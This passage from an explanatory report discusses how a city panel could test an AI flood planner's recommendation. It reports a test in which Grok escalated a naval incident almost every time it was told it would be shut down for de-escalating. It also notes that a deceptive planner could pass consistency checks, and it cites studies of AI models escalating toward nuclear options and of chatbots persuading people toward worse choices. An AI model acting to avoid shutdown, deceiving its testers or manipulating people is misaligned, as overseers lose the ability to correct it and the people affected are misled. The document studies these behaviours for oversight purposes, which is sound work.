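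Both cases come from research on human crisis decisions, and neither involved a modern AI. Petrov was right to distrust the computer, but distrust would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because their instruments were correct and fear may have affected how they read them. A flood panel could likewise misread a correct gauge. A simple precaution is to have someone who has not yet heard the alarm read the instruments aloud. Similarly, the chairman recommended a display for Aegis that showed directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

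### What a warning is worth

The planner's 90% may come from a model that has never faced this situation, so the panel can treat it as an alarm and ask how often such alarms are correct. That depends heavily on the base rate, the share of similar high waters that breach the dike.

Suppose that 5% of such high waters breach the dike. The planner gives a warning like this one before 95% of the breaches, but also in 10% of the high waters that the dike withstands. An engineer can then inspect the dike independently and get the right answer five times in six. The table shows what would happen in 2,400 of these high waters.

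| | Dike breaches | Dike holds | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high waters | 120 | 2,280 | 5% |
| Planner warns | 114 | 228 | 33% |
| Planner warns, inspector finds danger | 95 | 38 | 71% |
| Planner warns, inspector finds the dike sound | 19 | 190 | 9% |

When the planner warns of a breach, the chance of one is one in three. The planner detects nearly every breach, but the dike holds nineteen times as often as it fails, so even a modest false alarm rate produces two false alarms for every true one. The warning alone would imply a 90% risk only if nearly half of all such high waters breached the dike.

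The same calculation is quick with odds. The odds of a breach start at 1 to 19. A warning is 9.5 times as likely before a breach as otherwise (95% divided by 10%), which brings the odds to 1 to 2. An inspection that is right five times in six multiplies the odds by five if it finds danger, giving 5 to 2, and divides them by five if it finds the dike sound, giving 1 to 10.

Even at the lower risk of one in three, flooding is still the better choice, because the break-even point is about 8.3%. On the planner's other figures, refusing leads to 667 expected deaths and flooding to 217. If the inspector finds danger, the gap widens to 1,429 expected deaths for refusing and 293 for flooding. If the inspector finds the dike sound, the options are almost tied, at 182 for refusing and 168 for flooding, and refusing would be better if the flood killed 165 people in the district instead of 150. A second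 independent inspection that also found the dike sound would reduce the risk to about 2%, and refusing would then clearly be better, at 39 expected deaths against 154.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of such high waters breach the dike, the risk after a warning is about 9%, and if 20% do, it is 70%. Members can also disagree about which floods count as similar. Someone who favours approval might count only the highest waters on record, and someone who favours refusal might count every wet spring. The city should settle the definition before the flood season, while nobody knows whether it will support approval or refusal.

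It also has to find out how often the planner gives false alarms. Engineers can test it on records of past high waters, including the many that caused no breach, as long as its developers did not use those records to build it. Most dikes have rarely or never breached, so the city would need records from other places, and the estimates would still be rough. If the supplier can show that dikes given a 90% chance of failure do fail nine times in ten, the panel should use the 90% as it stands, because that figure already includes the base rate.

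### What makes a check independent

The calculation works only if the inspector's mistakes are independent of the planner's. If a second inspector just repeats the first one's finding of danger, the risk remains 71%, but a panel that counted the repetition as new evidence would wrongly estimate it at 93%. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar error when they treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The four people who reported to the captain of the Vincennes may also have been passing on the same mistaken belief.

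The panel can test a proposed check by listing the ways the planner might be wrong and asking whether each would also affect the check. The table shows this test for a slipped river gauge and for a failure model designed for a different kind of dike.

| Check | Would a slipped gauge mislead it? | Would an unsuitable failure model mislead it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the planner again | Yes | Yes |
| Give the same readings to a different AI | Yes | Perhaps not |
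| Read a painted depth marker by hand | No | It does not test the model |
| Examine the dike for leaks and movement | No | No |

A second AI used as a check would repeat any error in the readings. It would also repeat errors in old records, and outdated data probably contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI improved the presentation of the claim but did not test it.

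An inspector can also lose independence by hearing someone else's estimate first. In the Greek experiment, teachers gave marks close to the one they had seen, regardless of who had supposedly proposed it. The engineer should therefore write down her findings before anyone tells her the planner's estimate. Although she will know that the river is high, nobody needs to tell her that the panel is considering whether to flood the district.

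The engineer should report her findings straight to the panel by phone or radio, not through the planner. She could examine one place the planner suggests and another she picks herself. An honest planner may direct her to the weakest part of the dike, so ignoring its advice would waste time. But if the planner chooses every location, it also controls what evidence the panel will see.

For a single dike, the city would need a painted marker, a radio and an engineer on call. An inspection would also take up some of the six hours, if there is time for one at all. The bigger drawback may be the danger to the engineer, who has to walk on a dike that could fail beneath her. She would also miss one in six of the dikes that were about to breach, so the city should keep moving people away from the river even if she reports that the dike is sound.

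## Testing how far the proposal depends on the wording of the question

An independent inspection can test the planner's estimate of the danger, but the planner's recommendation for dealing with that danger may depend on how someone worded the question. Suppose a city official typed "the survival of our city depends on this decision" before asking for advice. If the planner would have proposed a milder step without that sentence, the panel should know this before it gives the recommendation any weight.

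The evidence comes from AI language models in simulated crises, nearly all of them wars. These models generate text in response to a prompt, which is the instructions and question they receive.

### Survival wording in nuclear scenarios

Early experiments showed that such models could escalate a conflict, but they did not show which words caused the escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of countries in simulated war games. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

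Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, directly tested the effect of wording. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed country and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often each model chose to threaten or use nuclear force.

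Each escalation question had a plain version and two versions with added sentences. One added sentence described the situation as a threat to the country's survival, and another raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, either a large "strategic" one or a smaller "tactical" one. The added sentences did not change the events in the scenario. The table shows how often each model chose a nuclear option.

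| Model | Plain version | With survival and strategic-strike sentences | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | +4.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.6% | +2.2 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | 9.6% | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% | −0.5 |

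Only the three largest increases were statistically significant. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

Jensen and colleagues never tested the survival sentence alone, so its own effect is unknown. Some of the increase may come from the sentence about a strike, which draws attention to that option. DeepSeek chose nuclear options 2.8 points more often in the strategic version than in the tactical one, although both contained survival wording, so the description of the strike made some difference. To measure how survival wording affects its planner, a panel should therefore change only that wording.

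The country the model advised mattered more, as noted in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by Scale AI, which co-produced the benchmark. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some of the difference may appropriately reflect countries' different nuclear policies. For example, a quarter of the answers they examined from models advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

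### Different answers to the same question

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A panel that asks its planner once may see an answer that the next run would contradict. Asking two or three times helps only a little, because a planner that recommends flooding in six runs out of ten will still recommend it three times in a row about one time in five.

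The researchers also shuffled the options before every run, so some of the disagreement may come from their order. Order made little difference in the escalation questions, where each position drew between 17% and 23% of a model's answers (an even spread would be 20%). But in the arms-control questions, which had only two options, Llama picked the second option 65% of the time. A request to approve or refuse a flooding also has two options, so the panel should check for the same effect.

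A fixed list can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues repeated 17 of the questions with "None of the above" added and asked any model that chose it to describe its own proposal. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, and 8 of those 12 proposals combined several measures. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

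Two of the researchers then compared the 40 proposals the models had written themselves with the original options. For 28 of them, at least one researcher judged that the proposal matched the answer the same model had usually given before, which suggests that the fixed list had not badly distorted the results. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful. If the flood planner can only flood the district or do nothing, it might choose flooding, even though it would propose something in between if it could.

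### Simulated crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions of the actions, not the scores. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward scored 175, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850.

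Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory then won. The median of GPT-5.2's most extreme action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's median was around 850 in both kinds of game.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The rules may partly explain this, since territory went to whichever side escalated further and a model that conceded would usually have lost territory. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. This is plausible but untested. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that nobody yet knows the source of AI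 escalation.

Something other than the deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, because no scenario in the main comparison was run both with and without a deadline. In two of the scenarios with a deadline, the models were also told that their country or government might not survive.

| Scenario | Deadline | Survival wording | GPT-5.2's peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an alliance | None | No | 125–250 |
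| Rising power against declining power | None | No | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | No | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | 12 turns | No | 850–950 |
| Threat to overthrow the government | 20 turns | Yes | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a nuclear first strike | 15 turns | Yes | 950–1,000 |

Survival wording cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also escalated further in the minerals and standoff scenarios, which did not contain that wording. GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents, playing Gemini in five of its eight games with a deadline but in only one game without. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. He also mentions, without giving figures, earlier rounds in which no deadline was in force and GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when told that survival required striking first. These rounds suggest that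 the deadline affected this model more than the survival wording did. The flood panel should therefore also check the planner's prompt for urgent language about time, which is a separate concern from how a deadline affects the panel's own judgment.

Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in full nuclear war because of accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace its choice with one up to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and accidents raised both to full nuclear war (1,000), while Gemini started the only full nuclear war that was deliberate.

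A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the 46 accidents in the tournament could only make actions more extreme, and that Payne's totals count them as if the models had chosen them. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain GPT-5.2's change. Replacing the model's two accidents with the actions it chose would lower its median peak only from 900 to roughly 800.

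### Tests of newer models

Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) ran an informal test in November 2026 that resembles the flood example. An enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs. When it played China, with only the names swapped, it never struck the United States.

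The model's stated reasons changed to fit its choice. Its explanation as the United States was that the strike was proportionate because it would prevent as many deaths as it caused, while its explanation as China was that equal numbers of deaths made the strike hard to justify. It never gave nationality as a reason. A panel therefore has to compare its planner's answers to different versions of the question to find out whether the wording influenced them, because the planner's explanations cannot show this.

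The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, so a test of one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same developer. The city would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the planner.

In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, five models managing a minor naval incident always chose to de-escalate. He then added a sentence saying that if the model de-escalated again, parliament would permanently shut it down and replace it with equally competent diplomats. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other models almost never did. Only that sentence changed, so it clearly caused the escalation, although the threat was to the AI and not to a country. If the flood planner's prompt includes anything about replacing the planner, the panel should remove it.

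Other kinds of rewording can matter too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7 did so only very slightly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear scenario in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. A city with two official languages could easily test its planner in both.

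### Asking the planner again

Scale AI recommends that anyone testing a model on such questions repeat each prompt, shuffle the options, vary the wording and the country, and check whether the options leave out an answer the model would give. The flood panel can run much the same checks in about half an hour if the city prepares for them.

The panel first needs the exact prompt that led to the proposal, including any standing instructions from the supplier. A technician saves it with the river readings, so that a change in the river cannot explain a change in the answer. Each run starts a new session with no record of the planner's earlier answers. The planner may recommend flooding the district, starting with a holding action, refusing, or another option that it describes. It also estimates the chance that the dike will fail.

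The technician then runs the original prompt and three variations of it:

- **Shuffled options.** The wording stays the same, but the options appear in a different order each time.
- **No survival wording.** "The city will not survive" becomes "the planner expects 2,000 deaths if the dike fails". Simply deleting the sentence could remove information that the planner needs.
- **Parties exchanged.** The planner reads that it advises the residents of the district instead of the city. The dike, the river and the expected deaths on each side stay the same.

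This invented tally shows what 20 runs of each might produce.

| Version | Flood the district | Holding action or other proposal | Refuse | Median estimate of dike failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| Shuffled options | 17 | 3 | 0 | 90% |
| No survival wording | 9 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Parties exchanged | 7 | 11 | 2 | 70% |

Shuffling the options made no real difference, since the gap between 18 and 17 is well within what chance would produce. Removing the survival wording halved the number of runs that recommended flooding. If the wording had no influence, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. The wording changed the planner's recommendation but not its estimate of the chance that the dike would fail, which stayed at 90%.

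The last row is more worrying. The dike is equally weak whichever side the planner advises, so the planner's estimate should not have fallen to 70%. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and the panel cannot tell which from the tally. The panel should rely more on the engineer's inspection and ask what data the planner used in each version.

Flooding the district could still be justified. Even at 70%, the planner's other figures give 1,400 expected deaths if the panel refuses and 290 if it approves. But the tally shows that the panel should not treat the planner's recommendation as an argument separate from those figures. Without the survival wording, the planner suggested something other than immediate flooding in half of its runs, although its original proposal called flooding the only measure that could work. The panel should ask for the details of those suggestions at once, but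 refusing simply because the answers varied could mean rejecting a justified action.

The technician can also change a fact to see whether the recommendation changes when it should. By the planner's own figures, flooding causes fewer expected deaths than refusing only if it would kill fewer than 1,620 people in the district. The technician can tell the planner to assume 3,000 deaths there instead of 150. If the planner still recommends flooding, it is probably giving the district's residents less weight than the city's, or ignoring the numbers. In Fitoussi's test, Claude and GPT always refused once a strike would kill three enemy civilians for each citizen saved. Grok still struck in 41% of runs when the ratio was 30 to 1.

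The runs take little time if the planner is a language model, which can answer many prompts at once. A planner that simulates the whole river might take an hour per answer, so the city would have to run the tests on old floods before the season starts. The contract with the supplier also has to give the panel access to the full prompt.

A panel member could also keep rewording the question until the planner gives the answer that member wants. The city can prevent this by deciding in advance which wordings to use and how many times to run them, and by showing the panel every result.

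### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

Rewording the question cannot reveal that the river gauge has slipped, because all 80 runs use the same false reading and may all wrongly recommend flooding.

A model can also make the same bad judgment consistently. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. A deceptive planner that recognised the test could keep its answers consistent on purpose.

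Rewording the question can therefore reveal that a planner is unreliable, but passing this test does not prove that it is reliable. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) similarly considers war games that use language models useful for exposing a model's failures, but argues that none should inform a response to a real crisis without a documented safety case that others can audit.

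## Checking the claim that there is no other way

The planner still presents flooding as the only measure that can work in time, although test runs without survival wording often produced other suggestions. The phrase "the only measure" combines three claims: that doing nothing is intolerable, that no alternative is good enough, and that flooding the district would work. A panel that confirms the danger may accept all three claims, because a real threat makes people feel they must act, and flooding is the only option they are given.

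To judge whether doing nothing is intolerable, the panel needs evidence about the threat, such as the false-alarm record that lowered the planner's 90% estimate to one in three. It also needs to know what protection will continue if it refuses the proposal. City crews will keep patrolling the dike and running the pumps whatever the panel decides, so a planner that assumes they stop will overstate how many people would die if the panel refused.

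One workable alternative disproves the claim that there is no other way, but nobody can prove the claim, since someone may always think of another option. So the panel should ask which measures the planner considered and what fact ruled out each one. If the planner rejected sandbags as too slow, the panel can call the depot to check. If the planner can't list any alternatives, its designers may have given it only the proposed measure to simulate.

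The claim that flooding would work needs separate evidence. An outside engineer can calculate how far and how soon the river would fall at the dike. If the level takes eight hours to drop and the dike fails in six, people in the district would die without the dike being saved, even if the danger was real and no better option existed. An action may also be wrong even when it is the last one available, and none of this evidence can settle that moral question.

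### The option missing from the flood example

Suppose the city could instead evacuate its lowest streets and reinforce the weakest stretch of dike with sandbags. The evacuation would cause 20 expected deaths, mostly among hospital patients, and together the measures would remove 70% of the risk. If *p* is the chance that the dike fails, this option leads to 20 + 600*p* expected deaths, while flooding leads to 150 + 200*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 32.5%, and evacuating and reinforcing the dike is better when *p* is lower.

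| Chance that the dike fails | Do nothing | Flood the district | Evacuate and sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,800 | 330 | 560 |
| 71% | 1,429 | 293 | 449 |
| 33% | 667 | 217 | 220 |
| 20% | 400 | 190 | 140 |
| 9% | 182 | 168 | 75 |
| 2% | 40 | 154 | 32 |

Flooding the district causes fewer deaths than doing nothing whenever the risk is above 8.3%. A panel that compares only those two options would therefore choose flooding at any risk between 8.3% and 32.5%, although evacuation would cause even fewer deaths. At 20%, the panel would know that flooding causes 210 fewer deaths than doing nothing, but not that it causes 50 more than evacuation.

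At the revised risk of one in three, flooding prevents 450 more deaths than doing nothing but only about three more than evacuation. The panel could reasonably choose evacuation, because the city can halt an evacuation but cannot reverse a flood. Evacuation would also have the lower death toll if flooding killed 154 people in the district instead of 150.

The third option also makes the engineer's inspection more useful. With only two options, the panel would flood the district whatever she found, because flooding was slightly better even if she thought the dike was sound. With three, it would flood if she found danger (71%) and evacuate if she did not (9%). That leads to about 57 fewer expected deaths than flooding without an inspection.

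None of this rules out flooding. At the planner's risk estimate of 90%, flooding leads to 230 fewer expected deaths than evacuation if it removes more than about 77% of the risk. The panel could also combine options by moving people out of the district first. If that halved the deaths there to 75, flooding would be better than evacuating the city at any risk above about 14%.

A poor alternative can lead the panel to wrongly refuse a proposal. Suppose the chance of failure really is 90%, and evidence available at the time would have shown that the sandbags and evacuation remove only 30% of the risk. Choosing them then leads to 1,280 expected deaths instead of 330. The panel has to check the 70% as carefully as the planner's figures.

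### Decisions with only one option

Managers often settle for one option even when there is no emergency. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) reviewed 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of them public agencies. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. Those decisions failed 30% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest.

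One air-conditioning manufacturer spent eight years trying to develop a part for a solar heat pump that another company had offered it. After the chief executive accepted the idea, nobody would question it or look for another way to heat homes efficiently. The manufacturer gave up only when falling energy prices removed the reason for the project. Nutt also found that managers felt pressed to take the first workable idea even when there was no real deadline.

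Nutt's earlier *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* covers 168 decisions. According to its abstract, managers had the most success when they combined ideas from several sources, but they seldom did so.

Nutt's measure of success limits what the flood panel can learn from these figures. Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it into use and kept using it for two years, so a merger counted as a success once it was complete. By that standard, flooding a district would always count as a success. Nutt reports that decisions that stayed in use also tended to get better ratings, but the ratings came from people responsible for carrying out the decisions.

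Nutt also observed managers rather than assigning them to consider one option or several. Managers with more time and money may have found more options and also been more likely to succeed for other reasons, in which case the 14-point difference overstates the benefit of having alternatives. His cases came from interviews, usually about a decision the main interviewee had made and chosen to discuss. In his later book *Why Decisions Fail* (Berrett-Koehler), he warns that organisations tend to cover up failures. The decisions he studied were everyday ones about matters such as equipment and pricing, so they show how common single-option decisions are but not how much harm they do in a crisis.

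### Dynamiting the levee at Caernarvon

In 1927, Louisiana officials faced a choice much like the flood panel's. The Mississippi was already high when more than 14 inches of rain fell on New Orleans on 15 April and disabled the city's pumps. According to *Great Flood of 1927*, an article in 64 Parishes' online encyclopaedia of Louisiana, state officials believed the levees (river dikes) were bound to break. The city would escape flooding only if the break came downstream.

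64 Parishes recounts that leading bankers and businesspeople pressed the state's governor, O. H. Simpson, to breach the levee below the city. He agreed, despite strong objections from the people who lived there. According to L'Observateur's *Great Flood marks Diamond Anniversary*, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover and the Army's chief engineer, Edgar Jadwin, also authorised the plan.

Engineers began blasting at Caernarvon, 13 miles south of the city, on 29 April and used 39 tons of dynamite over ten days. Trucks had moved residents out in the two days before the blasting. 64 Parishes gives their number as 10,000, while a news report from the time, Papers Past's *Dyke Dynamited*, gives 5,000 and says a few chose to stay in their homes. The breach grew to about a kilometre wide, and Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *1927 Crevasse at Caernarvon* (2012) reports the river flowed through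 it for 108 days.

The residents had been promised full compensation. Financial leaders in New Orleans expected claims of $2 million to $6 million, but the claims came to $35 million. Thousands received nothing, and the others received an average of $274. The fund also had to pay for the refugees' food.

The people who wanted the levee broken also estimated what it would cost everyone else, and the claims came to almost six times their highest estimate. Some claims may have been too high, but an underestimate that large would matter in the flood example, where the estimate of 150 deaths in the district comes from a planner that works for the city.

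64 Parishes and State Affairs both conclude that the blasting was unnecessary, because a natural breach later eased the pressure on the city's levees. But nobody on 29 April knew where or when the river would break through, so the later breach does not by itself make the approval wrongful. Whether it was wrongful depends on how likely such a breach seemed at the time. The officials knew that a break in the right place would spare the city, so waiting was a possible alternative, though a dangerous one.

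A stronger criticism is that the officials could have handled the breach better even if it was necessary. They could have asked someone outside the city to estimate the losses and secured enough money before the blasting began. The flood panel should likewise compare ways of carrying out a drastic action, as well as alternatives to it.

### An adviser that writes the list

An adviser can influence a choice through the options it lists, even if it describes each one accurately. Suppose the planner's options are to flood one district, flood two or do nothing. Flooding one district then looks like a compromise, and the panel may spend its six hours comparing the three without noticing that evacuation is missing.

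A short list of options can also help. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game. When an AI narrowed the actions available to them, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and slightly better than the AI alone. But the AI was already much better at the game than unaided people. The researchers could also measure results over many games and adjust how much choice to leave the players, whereas a flood planner making its first request of this kind has no such record.

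The adviser may also assume that people will carry out its plan perfectly. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a chess move is the best one only if the player can find the right moves afterwards. Flooding the district might likewise work only if crews open the dike at exactly the right place and close every road in time. The panel should ask what happens if the crews are an hour late.

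The planner could instead warn the panel of the danger without recommending an action. *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of help among about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI told players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

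Instructions improved the immediate move most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Alerts helped less at first but improved later moves as well. Both were better than no help. One player quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the instructions "without calculating".

The AI's advice in this experiment was highly accurate, so the later mistakes came from following good advice. A flood panel that just follows the planner may be badly prepared for the next decision, such as what to do when a road out of the district closes. Alerts alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of instructions, but weaker players gained less from them, so a panel needs engineers who can act on an alert. Poulidis and colleagues think instructions are better when there is no time to reflect, such as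 when a pilot must avoid a collision, but six hours usually leaves a panel time to start with an alert.

### An adviser that argues for its proposal

The panel will probably want to question the planner about its recommendation. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Bayreuth on how such a conversation can affect a choice that has a right answer. Some of the 3,700 participants played advisers or banks. Those who played investors chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. Once an investor had decided how much to invest, one fund paid more whatever the market did.

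For example, one fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before market gains or losses, which are the same for both funds, an investor would keep 89.2 out of every 100 units in the first fund (98 × 0.91) and 91.2 in the second (94 × 0.97).

The researchers randomly told a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one fund. They gave it no arguments and did not tell investors about the instruction. Some investors read that the chatbot came from their bank, which might earn a bonus from their choice. Others talked to a human adviser who earned a commission if they chose a particular fund. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

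| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore helped when it promoted that fund and did more harm than the human advisers when it promoted the other. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no measurable difference, though they did not know which choice would earn the bonus. In a smaller test with people who said they were professional financial advisers, the gap between humans and the chatbot was smaller but remained.

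When the researchers simply asked the same model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. So an accurate planner can still mislead a panel if its instructions favour one outcome, for example if the supplier has told it to protect the city above all else. This is another reason to read the full prompt.

The investors had only a few pounds at stake, and the worse fund often paid almost as much. A panel deciding about people's lives has more reason to check, and it has engineers to help. It should still compare the options on paper without the planner, because a simple calculation would have protected the investors.

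Arguing with the planner is a poor way to check its claim that there is no other way. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues, followed 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's brands to invest in. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that when consultants questioned the model's answers, it generally defended them instead of reconsidering, and its arguments became more forceful the harder they pushed. The researchers recommend checking an AI's answers outside the conversation.

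*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, possibly because it includes people who never challenged the model. Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer, in which case the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its original answer. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a current planner would respond.

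Other models have the opposite fault. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models often gave up their answers when a user disagreed. One casual style of objection succeeded 84.5% of the time on average, while a rebuttal with full reasoning succeeded 56.1% of the time. A planner that drops its proposal under questioning may therefore be giving way to a confident panel member, and one that keeps defending it may still be wrong. The panel learns more by phoning the sandbag depot to check the planner's claim than from either response.

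### Listing alternatives before reading the proposal

The panel can protect itself from the planner's arguments by making its own list first. This takes about 45 minutes:

1. The technician gives the panel the alert alone: the river level, the weak stretch of dike and the time left. The planner's proposal stays closed.
2. The panel writes down its objective without naming a measure, for example "as few deaths as possible in the city and the district". "Lower the river at the dike" would already favour flooding.
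3. Each member spends ten minutes alone writing down at least two measures, including one that would not harm the district.
4. The panel combines the lists and phones the people who would carry out each measure, asking how long it would take, how much risk it would remove and whom it might kill.
5. The panel opens the planner's proposal and enters it in the same table as the other options, including doing nothing.
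6. In a new session, the technician gives the planner the full list, asks what is missing and has it estimate the results of every option from the same river data.
7. The panel records why it rejected each option and what new fact would make it reconsider.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, note that researchers have long considered identifying objectives a critical step in making good decisions. In Nutt's cases, 70% of decisions that began with an objective were still in use after two years, compared with 56% of those that began with a ready-made idea. These figures have the same limits as his others, but writing down an objective takes only a few minutes.

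Consulting the planner at step 6 lets it find gaps in the panel's list without setting the starting point. Experts who took part in *GroundWork* (2026) welcomed similar help from a language model but wanted to keep control of professional judgment. They disagreed about when the help was most useful, so the best time to consult the planner is uncertain.

The panel meets only for drastic actions, so its members will guess that the planner has proposed flooding somewhere, even while the proposal stays closed. But they will have to think about other measures before they read the planner's argument for it.

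The procedure takes time that the city may need to carry out the measures. Crews should start filling sandbags as soon as the alert arrives, before the panel has made its list. The city can also save time by listing possible measures before the flood season, with phone numbers and realistic completion times, so that the panel only has to update the list. If the alert arrives with half an hour left, the panel should skip the ten minutes of writing and compare the planner's proposal with the prepared list.

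## Weighing a desperate gamble

A panel that has listed its possible measures may find that people would die under every one. People who see only losses ahead often accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Psychologists attribute this to the way people judge losses, while political scientists point to leaders who will be ruined by any failure and so have no reason to care how bad it is.

### How a loss makes a gamble attractive

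In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of those who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

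The effect has held up fairly well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people and found the effect again, though clearly smaller. The psychologist David Mandel had objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", but a replication in Data Colada's *Exactly* (2013) also found the effect with more precise wording.

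The wording of a choice may sway people even when the danger is real. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a survey from autumn 2020 that asked 1,000 Americans how their state should relax its COVID-19 rules, with 600 deaths a week at stake. The wording changed the share who chose the certain option by only about five percentage points, which could be chance. But most of the 11 other estimates Gaines collected from that year showed a clear effect, though none matched the original. In his own survey, the gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 and 6 points among those who did not. The first group is too small to prove anything, but its result gives no sign that a close threat protects people from the effect. Expertise may not protect them either, since Gaines relays Kahneman's recollection that Tversky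 got the same result with public-health officials.

Tversky and Kahneman explained such choices with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often their present situation, and each additional loss affects them less than the one before. In the standard version, a gain of *x* has a value of *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25 times *x* to the power 0.88. The table applies these formulas to the disease problem.

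| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
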